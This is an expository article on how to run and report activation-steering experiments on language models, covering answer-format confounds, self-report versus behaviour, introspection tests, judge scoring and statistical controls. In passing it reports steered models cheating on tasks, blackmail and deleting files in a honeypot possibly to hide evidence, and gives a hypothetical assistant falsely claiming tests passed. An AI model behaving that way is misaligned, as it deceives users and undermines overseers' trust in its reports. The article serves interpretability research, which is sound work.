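A steering test can only show an effect on what the researchers measured. They may want to know whether a vector makes a model more cautious or more willing to refuse, but they usually record the probability of a multiple-choice letter, the model's answers to a questionnaire or a score from another model. A vector can change any of these measures without changing the behaviour, or the reverse.

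### The letter or the meaning

Researchers often make a vector from multiple-choice questions and test it on more questions in the same format. If "C" always means "expected", a vector that only makes the model more likely to write "C" will appear to have changed the model's judgement. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tests for this by keeping the vector fixed and changing which letter stands for which answer.

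The main experiments used NormBank, a dataset of social norms in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected, depending on the context. Cooking on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified such cases, answering A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. The researchers made three difference-of-means vectors for each model: from taboo to normal, from normal to expected and from taboo to expected. They then reassigned the letters and steered the models on new cases.

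Suppose the letters are reassigned so that A stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. The taboo-to-expected vector should then favour A over B if it encodes the meaning, but should still favour C over A if it encodes the letters.

The table shows how much steering changed the log-probability of the target answer relative to the starting answer. The values are averages over models and vectors, with the effect of random vectors subtracted.

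| A, B and C stand for | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo (reversed) | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

In every new arrangement, the vectors moved the models more towards the original letters than towards the intended meaning. In two arrangements they moved the models away from the intended meaning.

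### Why the reversed format averages zero

The same study uses an index of how consistently steering moves answers towards the intended meaning. For each combination of model and vector, the researchers calculate

(average shift, minus the shift from a random vector) / (standard deviation of that difference across cases)

and then average over the 12 combinations. An average difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4 gives an index of 5. A high index therefore means that steering moved nearly every case the same way, which it could do even if each shift were small.

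| Answer format | Index |
|---|---|
| Original letters | 4.94 |
| Reversed letters (A and C swapped) | 0.00 |
| Direct (the words "taboo", "normal" and "expected") | 5.49 |
| Opaque (made-up codewords, such as "wug" for expected) | 4.71 |

Steering could have affected the reversed letters even though the result was zero. For example, each vector might raise the score of the letter it originally pointed to by 1 and lower that of the letter it pointed away from by 1, whatever those letters now stand for.

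| Vector | Change in letter scores | Shift in meaning, original | Shift in meaning, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo to normal | A −1, B +1 | B − A = 2 | B − C = 1 |
| Normal to expected | B −1, C +1 | C − B = 2 | A − B = 1 |
| Taboo to expected | A −1, C +1 | C − A = 2 | A − C = −2 |

These shifts average 2 in the original format and exactly 0 in the reversed one, while shifts from vectors that followed the meaning would average 2 in both. The experiment shows a similar cancellation in the reversed format, where 6 to 8 of the 12 combinations had positive shifts, depending on which random vector the researchers subtracted.

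By the same arithmetic, if the vectors followed only the letters, the average shift would be zero whenever two labels swapped letters and about −2.3 when all three labels changed letters. Most of the measured shifts are higher, which suggests that the vectors also carry some of the labels' meaning.

The high scores for words and codewords support that reading, though the score for words is weaker evidence. The researchers made another vector from prompts that contained a label but no scenario. It raised the label words nearly as much as the original vectors did, so promoting the word "expected" could explain most of the original vectors' effect on those words. The new vector had little effect on the codewords, so the same explanation doesn't work for them.

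Even where steering moved the meaning, it made the models no better at telling which of two matched contexts, such as the chef and the engineer, was more acceptable. With the original letters, it made them about 1.5 percentage points worse than random vectors did.

### How general is the problem?

The researchers also replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and shuffled the order of the rows. A vector that had favoured C now favoured Z or 3, though less strongly, and the effect depended more on the label than on its row. In Mistral 7B, the shift fell from 4.7 with the original letters to 1.0 with X, Y and Z and 0.3 with numbers.

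The vectors probably affected the letters because they were extracted just before the answer, after the model had read the answer options. Vectors extracted at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, had 98% less effect on the letters, but they also had little effect on the meaning, so moving the extraction point did not fix the problem. Averaging vectors from all six ways of assigning the letters worked better. In Llama and Gemma, the averaged vectors affected meaning more than letters, while the original vectors had done the opposite.

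Some vectors follow the meaning of the answers more than their letters, even without correction. Qwen's vectors did so in the test with shuffled rows. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, ok or good, steering did so in all five new arrangements, averaged over the four models. A researcher therefore has to repeat the check for each vector and set of questions.

Panickssery and colleagues had guarded against the problem by making each answer letter stand for the behaviour about equally often. This seems to have worked. When the researchers swapped the letters on questions about hallucination and refusal, the published vectors for those behaviours had 94% to 110% of their original effect on Llama 2. But choosing an answer that describes a refusal is different from refusing.

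### From multiple choice to free text

The researchers therefore steered Llama 2 with the published vectors while it answered open questions, and three judge models scored the answers from 0 to 10. The multiple-choice columns show the change in the log-probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, relative to the other answer.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice, 13B | Multiple choice, 7B | Free text, 13B | Free text, 7B |
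|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | +3.81 | +2.82 | +2.72 | +0.29 |
| Refusal | +3.76 | +2.80 | +0.10 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy | −0.66 | −0.29 | +0.49 | +1.74 |

The multiple-choice results suggest that the refusal vector works and the sycophancy vector doesn't, but the free-text results suggest the opposite. In free text, only the 7B model's increase in sycophancy was statistically clear. Raj also failed to increase refusal in free text when testing more recent models, so the mismatch is not limited to Llama 2.

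### Reporting risk and taking it

Questionnaires are an easy way to measure a model's dispositions, but they work only if the model's description of itself matches what it does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether it does by steering four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two gambling tasks that psychologists use on people. The player decides how many cards to turn over in one task and how many times to pump a balloon in the other. Each extra card or pump can earn more but risks a loss. The researchers measured self-report with a Big Five personality questionnaire and with DOSPERT, a questionnaire specifically about willingness to take risks.

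The researchers made vectors in nine ways, which fall into four groups. Some vectors came from task instructions, such as an order to flip as many cards as possible. Others came from the model's own choices, by comparing its activations on boards where it would flip many cards with those on boards where it would flip few. A third group came from descriptions of risk-takers, and a fourth from broad personality profiles that never mention risk.

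Kocielnik and colleagues added each vector at the same layers and strength in both kinds of test. They ran the tests in separate sessions so that the model's answers to one could not influence its answers to the other. They measure an effect as the difference between the results of adding and subtracting a vector, divided by the standard deviation of that difference for random vectors. They count an effect only if this ratio exceeds 3.5.

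| Source of the vector | Median effect on behaviour | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions about the task | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The descriptions and profiles affected self-report in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but affected behaviour in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and task. Steering a model to call itself a risk-taker did not make it take more risks. Stronger steering did not change this.

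Only the vectors from task instructions changed both outcomes, and much of their effect on behaviour came from cues other than risk. For example, an instruction to flip as many cards as possible refers to a large quantity as well as a risk. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 directions for quantities, response formats and similar cues from these vectors, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, and it no longer exceeded the threshold at any steering strength. Vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect.

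The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that changed self-report. Removing the part they shared with the self-report vectors left 92–97% of their effect on behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues could therefore combine a vector of each kind and control the two outcomes separately. When both vectors pushed towards risk, or both away from it, self-report and behaviour moved together in 91% of cases. When the self-report vector was reversed, they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk. These rates count only the direction of each change, and some of the changes may have been small.

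The behaviour measured in this study is also a stand-in. The researchers used the probabilities of the model's possible answers to a single decision, rather than having it play through a long series of gambles. Vectors derived from the model's choices in one task kept only 7% of their effect on the other task, which would be odd if they represented a general willingness to take risks. They may represent something specific to turning over cards or pumping balloons. The study gives good evidence that self-report cannot replace a test of behaviour, but much weaker evidence of a direction for risk-taking. It also supports Anthropic's decision to measure blackmail and choices between activities in its emotion study, since asking Claude how desperate it felt might have given a different result.

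### Asking a model whether it notices the push

Researchers usually can't check a model's report about its own internal state, because they don't know the right answer. When they steer the model by adding a vector, they know what has changed and can check the report against that change. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this method, called concept injection, in late 2025. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the experiments.

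1. Make a vector for a concept, such as bread.
2. Tell the model about the experiment without mentioning the concept.
3. Add the vector to the model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Ask the same question without adding a vector, to count false alarms.

According to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026), Claude Opus detected about one in five injections and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models Anthropic tested, but even they were highly unreliable at detecting injections.

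If a model writes about bread before it reports a thought about bread, it may have inferred the injection from its own text. *Introspection or entropy* compares this to learning that you are angry only by seeing your face in a mirror. A model that introspects should be able to report the thought before the thought affects what it writes.

Ordinary steering could produce even an immediate and correct report without any introspection. Adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread", whatever the question. It may also disturb the model in a way that makes it more likely to answer "yes". Together, these effects would produce "Yes, it's about bread" in a model with no access to its own state. Trials without an injection cannot rule this out, because neither effect occurs in them.

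Asking unrelated questions during an injection is a better control, but the researcher has to compare logits as well as answers. Suppose the injection raises the logit of "yes" by 2 relative to "no" on every question.

| Question | Probability of "yes" without injection | Probability of "yes" with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | 5% | 27% |
| Is the Earth flat? | 0.03% | 0.25% |

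Counting answers would make this look like detection, even though the push was the same on both questions. *Introspection or entropy* therefore compares the logits, and argues that the open models it tests do not introspect. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) likewise attributes apparent detection in Llama 3.1 8B to a general shift towards answering yes. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tested a larger model and found no case that met Lindsey's criteria at any layer or strength it covered.

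Other evidence is harder to explain this way. In experiments on an open model with 32 billion parameters, researchers injected one of nine concepts early in a conversation and asked the model about it later. The injection shifted answers to unrelated questions less than answers to the question about injection. When the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states, the model detected 39.9% of injections, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers also carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept had been injected. Identifying one of nine concepts every time takes 3.17 bits, so this is about half of what is needed.

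A low detection rate may also understate what a model can do, because developers often train chat models to deny having thoughts or feelings. In another experiment, ablating refusal directions raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. So the measured rate depends both on what a model may notice and on how readily it will claim to have a mental state.

Eleos AI, a research group that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, reviewed a year of this work in December 2026. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models, examined how trained denials affect the results, and tested how much of the results several explanations without introspection could account for. Shiller calls the evidence "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it.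 Only developers can examine the internals of the most plausible candidates for introspection, so Shiller says those developers should show that their models differ from open ones. That seems reasonable, because ordinary steering could explain the results in any model, and ruling it out requires access to activations and logits, which outsiders lack for Claude.

### What a judge model rewards

Free text avoids the problem with letters, but it has to be scored. Researchers usually use another model to do this, and the scores depend on what they ask it to look for.

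In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) count an intervention as successful if the intended topic appears in the text. Strengthening a feature for Paris, for example, should produce more references to Paris. They chose 210 open-ended prompts that could plausibly lead to many topics, because a question with one right answer, such as an integral, leaves little room for other topics. Llama 3.1 8B separately scores whether the text is grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt.

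This works for Paris because mentioning Paris is the behaviour the researchers want. It works less well for honesty. Suppose researchers steer a coding assistant towards honesty and ask whether its program passed the tests, when two failed. One version of the assistant replies that it values honesty above everything and can truthfully confirm that all the tests passed. Another replies that two tests failed. A judge that rates how strongly the text expresses honesty may prefer the first reply, which is a lie. The coherence score would not reveal the mistake either, because both replies are fluent and relevant.

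This kind of error is especially likely to inflate the scores of vectors made from descriptions. A description of a risk-taker contains words about thrills and speculation, so the vector may make a model write more of those words. A judge could then rate the model high on risk-taking even if it turns over no more cards than before.

A good scoring guide bases the score on what the model does. In the free-text tests on Llama 2, a response scored 10 for refusal if it explicitly withheld the requested help and 0 if it substantially provided it. The researchers also had two people score 180 of the responses without knowing which model or steering strength had produced them. The people's final scores correlated with the judges' at 0.93, and the two sets agreed on the direction of the steering effect in 10 of 12 comparisons. Such a check can show that a judge scores text as a person would, but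 not that the text is true. A person who saw only the coding assistant's first reply might believe it too.

When a model can act, researchers can check what it does as well as what it says. They can run its program and count the failed tests, or check whether files it was supposed to leave alone are still there. These checks matter most when the text contains no warning signs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, cheated more when steered with the "desperate" vector, though its reasoning sometimes stayed composed. Open-ended tasks also allow actions that a multiple-choice question would have left out, such as revealing an affair to the whole company instead of using it for blackmail.

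An action can still be ambiguous. When the steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted files in a honeypot, for example, it was unclear whether the model meant to hide evidence or the steering had damaged its reasoning.

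## How should a steering test be controlled and reported?

When adding a vector changes a model's behaviour, the concept the vector is named after is only one possible cause. Any vector of that size might have had the same effect, as might any vector made from the same examples, or a vector for a related concept. A control tests one of these explanations by replacing the vector with another that shares only some of its properties.

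### Random vectors are not always neutral

To make a random vector, a researcher draws each number from a normal distribution and rescales the result to the tested vector's length. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, the random vector's cosine with the tested vector is typically about 0.014, so the two are almost perpendicular. If the tested vector changes the behaviour and random vectors of the same length don't, the vector's length alone can't explain the change.

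A steering test should include random vectors as a control, because they can also change a model's behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered the open model OLMo-3.1-32B while it wrote stories. Their direction came from a probe that predicts whether the next event will change the relationships between characters. They used another model to label the events in each story, then measured the percentage that changed relationships, averaged over 100 stories per setting. The table gives strengths as multiples of the usual spread of activations along the direction, and changes in percentage points.

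| Strength | Push | Change from no steering | Change from the random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Add the vector | +17.13 | +23.70 |
| 16 | Subtract the vector | −24.36 | −17.78 |
| 16 | Add a random vector | −6.58 | |
| 32 | Add the vector | +26.07 | +33.88 |
| 32 | Subtract the vector | −32.70 | −24.88 |
| 32 | Add a random vector | −7.81 | |

Subtracting the vector seems to have a larger effect than adding it when the baseline is no steering, but adding it has the larger effect when the baseline is the random push. The random push lowered the score by about a quarter as much as subtracting the vector did, so researchers without this control would have attributed the whole fall from subtraction to the tested direction. Scores with the tested direction still differed from those with the random one by 18 to 34 points.

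Random pushes can also make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, but in other experiments they do very little. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) steered Qwen3-4B with vectors for three reasons not to answer: an ambiguous question, a gap in the model's knowledge and a harmful request. Random vectors caused no clear change in how often the model declined to answer, even as the push grew, although this control used only one run. In *Steering the Language Axis*, which steered from Chinese to English, the language direction cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.1%, while a random vector cut it only to 86.6%. These studies used different models, outcomes and strengths, so they can't show why random pushes mattered in one and not the others, and each new test needs its own random controls.

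### How many controls are enough?

Suppose the tested vector is no better than a random one. If a researcher ranks it among K random vectors by their effects, it is equally likely to land in any of the K + 1 places, so its chance of coming first is 1/(K + 1). That is the smallest one-sided p-value this comparison can give. In general,

p = (1 + number of controls that do at least as well) / (K + 1)

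The smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, with 5 controls, 0.05 with 19, and 0.01 with 99. Anthropic's test of evaluation awareness used ten random features as controls, so the p-value for any one vector could not be lower than 0.09.

Using more prompts does not make up for having too few control vectors. Jung and colleagues' 100 stories per setting are good evidence that the tested direction has a different effect from one particular random direction. But with a single control the formula gives 0.5 at best, and they acknowledge that one random direction can't represent random directions in general.

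Testing many vectors makes a false positive more likely. If a researcher tests 20 useless vectors independently and accepts any with a p-value of 0.05 or less, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's correction reduces this risk by multiplying the smallest of m p-values by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on. The researcher accepts results in that order until an adjusted p-value exceeds 0.05.

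Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the number of controls a test needs. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy with three kinds of control and required a corrected p-value below 0.01. With 100 controls of each kind, the smallest possible corrected value was 3 × 1/101, or 0.030, so no vector could have passed. With 320 of each kind, it was 0.0093. Jung and colleagues had the same problem in a separate analysis of their probes, which made 1,300 comparisons with 10,000 random resamples each. The smallest possible p-value was 0.0001, but the correction required one below 0.00004. They therefore did not treat the lack of significant results as evidence of no difference.

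### Matching the disruption instead of the length

A random vector of the same length may still disturb the model less than the tested vector, because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Researchers can instead match vectors on off-target KL, the KL divergence that each vector causes on prompts unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose the tested vector has length 10 and an off-target KL of 0.10, while a random vector of length 10 has an off-target KL of 0.01. KL grows roughly with the square of a vector's length, so the random vector needs a length of about 32 to match the tested vector's KL. If the tested vector still has the larger effect on the behaviour, general disruption of that size is a poor explanation for its effect.

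Luo and colleagues matched their vectors this way in Qwen3-14B, using only neutral prompts to set each coefficient. Adding the tested vector raised the logit of the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 relative to the sycophantic one, and subtracting it lowered the difference by 3.90. Random vectors raised the difference by an average of 1.12, so the tested direction clearly mattered, but about 26% of the effect did not require it.

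Control vectors with a cosine of around 0.3 to the tested vector had 73% of its effect. Beating random vectors therefore shows that the effect depends on direction, but many other directions would work almost as well. This pattern comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and the vectors at different cosines came from different kinds of control.

### Vectors from shuffled labels

To make a shuffled-label vector, the researcher uses the same example pairs, layer and averaging method as for the tested vector, but flips a coin for each pair to decide which activation to subtract from the other. This removes the consistent link to the behaviour. If the tested vector does much better, its success did not come merely from averaging differences between these examples.

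Shuffling removes less of the original direction than it seems to. In Luo and colleagues' test, about a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. For example, this can happen in a hypothetical set of 100 pairs where each pair's difference has a component of 3 along a shared direction u and a component of 4 along a direction specific to that pair.

| Labels | Average along u | Everything else | Length | Cosine with u |
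|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 0.4 | 3.03 | 0.99 |
| Shuffled | About 0.3 either way | 0.4 | 0.5 | About 0.6 either way |

Shuffling shrinks the component along u to a tenth, but it also shrinks the whole vector. Rescaling the shuffled vector to the original length brings its component along u back up to about 1.8. Using more pairs would not help, because both parts of the shuffled average shrink at the same rate.

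Luo and colleagues tested 320 shuffled vectors. Four outperformed the original vector, but all four had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they may have done well because they were nearly the same vector. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the cosines along with the p-value.

The average effect of shuffled vectors can also mislead, because about half of them point away from the behaviour and cancel out the rest. Raj tested 109 steering settings against 20 random vectors of the same length, 20 KL-matched vectors and 20 shuffled vectors. All three kinds of control had an average effect close to zero, but the tested vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile for random vectors in 96% of settings, for KL-matched vectors in 84%, and for shuffled vectors in only 72%.

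### Vectors for other concepts

Random vectors are unlike anything the model normally computes, so a steering vector may outperform them just because it carries some meaningful pattern. Comparing it with a vector for another concept tests this explanation. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model with a function vector for turning present-tense verbs into past-tense ones. As a baseline, they copied in activations from a run with correct examples at the chosen layer and every later one. The function vector had 54% of the baseline's effect, compared with about 18% for a random vector of the same length. Three other structured vectors of that length had between 61% and 67%, so outperforming the random vector did not show that the effect was specific to the past-tense function vector.

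In a Llama model, a vector for translating English into Spanish did beat its comparison vectors. Shih and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure how specific a vector is, and can't infer it from how the vector was made. The size of the push may partly explain why the Llama and Qwen results differed. The Qwen vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in the activation, and the Llama vector was 26 times as long.

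It helps to include both close and distant concepts as controls. Without steering, Qwen3-4B expressed doubt about a film character who does not exist. When Itai and colleagues subtracted their vector for harmful requests, it named an actress for the role. That vector affects admissions of ignorance as well as refusals of harmful requests, so "declining to answer" may describe it better than "refusing harm". If a neighbouring concept's vector also has an effect, the label may need correcting, but the original result can still be useful.

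Researchers can also test whether steering is specific by pushing towards each concept in turn and measuring the outcome for every concept. A push towards one concept should raise that concept's words more than the words of other concepts. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) runs this test with a different kind of intervention, which changes which of the model's subnetworks process each token. The two concepts that steered most strongly, religion and money, passed, while weaker ones were less specific.

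Testing some rival explanations requires different prompts rather than different vectors. A vector meant to reduce sycophancy should make a model correct users who are wrong and still agree with users who are right. Luo and colleagues tested both cases in two models, with two ways of scoring answers. In all four combinations, the vector increased support for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also reduced support for the correct answer when the user was right, which suggests that the vector partly made the model disagree with whatever the user said.

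### Asking for the behaviour in a prompt

The simplest control is to ask the model for the behaviour in the prompt. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) recommends always including this comparison. In one of its examples, the prompt tells the model to mention programming constructs, then asks how to make a cake.

If the prompt works and the vector fails, the model can produce the behaviour and the scoring method can detect it, so the problem is probably the vector or its settings. If both work equally well, the vector has no practical advantage on that task. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduces a steering method that beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in three models, but prompting remained better on AxBench.

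A vector and a prompt can produce similar results while working differently inside the model. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that popular steering methods do not reproduce how prompts change activations, partly because a prompt's influence varies from token to token. A prompt is therefore a good benchmark for how well a vector controls behaviour, but it provides little evidence about which internal feature causes that behaviour.

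Researchers should also run a strict test on a vector they expect to pass. Luo and colleagues' sycophancy vector failed their full test, which required it to beat all three kinds of control, both on average and on the prompts where it worked worst. A vector for switching from English to French passed the same kind of test in two models, so the standard could be met.

### Choosing the layer and strength on separate data

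Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless requests and a steering vector has no effect on that rate. On 100 prompts, the measured rate will have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points from chance alone. If a researcher tries 20 combinations of layer and strength, and their errors are independent, the highest measured refusal rate will be almost 16% on average. On new prompts, the rate for that same combination should fall back to about 10%.

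The researcher should use one set of prompts to make the vector, a second to choose the layer and strength, and a third to measure the effect. They should also test the random control vectors on the third set. If they tried 20 settings during tuning and then compared the vectors on the same prompts, the steering vector's result would be the best of 20 attempts, while each control's would come from only one.

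Choosing the model or task is also a form of selection. Jung and colleagues first tried two models on 30 stories per setting. They continued with OLMo because steering Gemma did not work as intended and strong steering ruined its text. They do not describe the main experiment as an independent replication, because its 100 random seeds included those from the first trial. Shih and colleagues chose their tasks, layers and strengths on separate data, then tested them on 64 new prompts. Because they had looked for strong effects, their results concern how steering works when it succeeds and do not measure how often it does.

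A report should state how many vectors, layers and strengths the researchers tried, including those that failed. Luo and colleagues fixed their main statistical rules before seeing the results and kept a record of abandoned runs. They thought of comparing the cosines only after seeing the results, and labelled that analysis as post hoc.

### An invented test from claim to report

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether adding a "caution" vector is enough to make a coding assistant ask before it deletes files. They make the vector from 150 pairs of examples and use 100 tasks to choose layer 20 and a coefficient of 3. The results below come from new tasks, with software that always picks the most probable token. A reply counts as asking only if it is readable.

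| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Asks before deleting, without steering | 24 of 200 tasks (12%) |
| Asks before deleting, with the caution vector | 136 of 200 tasks (68%) |
| Asks before deleting, with 19 KL-matched random vectors | Between 7% and 21%, depending on the vector |
| Asks before deleting, with a vector for pessimism | 34% |
| Asks before deleting, when the prompt tells it to | 93% |
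| Readable replies | 98% without steering, 94% with the caution vector |
| Needless questions on tasks that delete nothing | 3% without steering, 22% with the caution vector |
| Stops asking after ablation, on 100 other tasks where it had asked | 16 for the caution direction, 6 for a random direction |

The researcher compares the replies task by task. The model now asks in 116 of the 176 tasks where it had not asked before, and no longer asks in 4 of the 24 where it had. The probability of sufficiency is 116/176, or 0.66. The vector had a larger effect than all 19 random vectors, which gives a p-value of 0.05.

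The needless questions suggest that the vector partly makes the model ask more questions of every kind, and the result for pessimism suggests that the two vectors overlap. Ablation stopped the behaviour in only 16% of cases, so there is little evidence that the model depends on this direction when it asks without steering. The numbers justify this sentence:

"Adding this vector at layer 20 with a coefficient of 3 made the model ask before deleting files in 116 of 176 new tasks where it had not asked without the vector. None of 19 equally disruptive random vectors did so in as many tasks. The vector also increased the rate of needless questions on other tasks from 3% to 22%."

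These results do not show that caution causes the model to produce questions, because the researcher has not established that the vector represents caution or compared the steering strength with the feature's activation levels on ordinary text.

### The least evidence for each kind of claim

Every claim in the table also needs new prompts, a stated layer and strength, and a check that the text is still readable.

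| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| Adding the vector changes the behaviour | Results with and without steering on the same prompts, using a measure that can't change just because of the answer format |
| The effect depends on the direction of the push | The vector beats at least 19 random vectors that disturb the model equally |
| The effect is specific to the named concept | The vector beats shuffled-label vectors, with their cosines reported, and vectors for neighbouring concepts; opposite cases rule out simpler habits, such as always disagreeing |
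| Steering is a useful way to control the behaviour | A comparison with a plain prompt, and tests of side effects and other abilities |
| A natural amount of the feature is sufficient | The behaviour appears while the component along the direction stays within its ordinary range |
| The feature is necessary under the tested conditions | Ablating the direction stops the behaviour where it was present, ablating random directions does not, and other abilities survive |
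| The direction represents the concept | The direction behaves as predicted in new formats, and in cases where the concept and its likely substitutes predict different results |
| The model normally uses the direction to produce the behaviour | Natural amounts cause the behaviour, ablation stops it, and the effect passes through parts of the network that are active on ordinary text |
| The vector does not affect the behaviour | Weaker and stronger pushes also fail on enough prompts to rule out a meaningful effect, while another vector succeeds in the same set-up |
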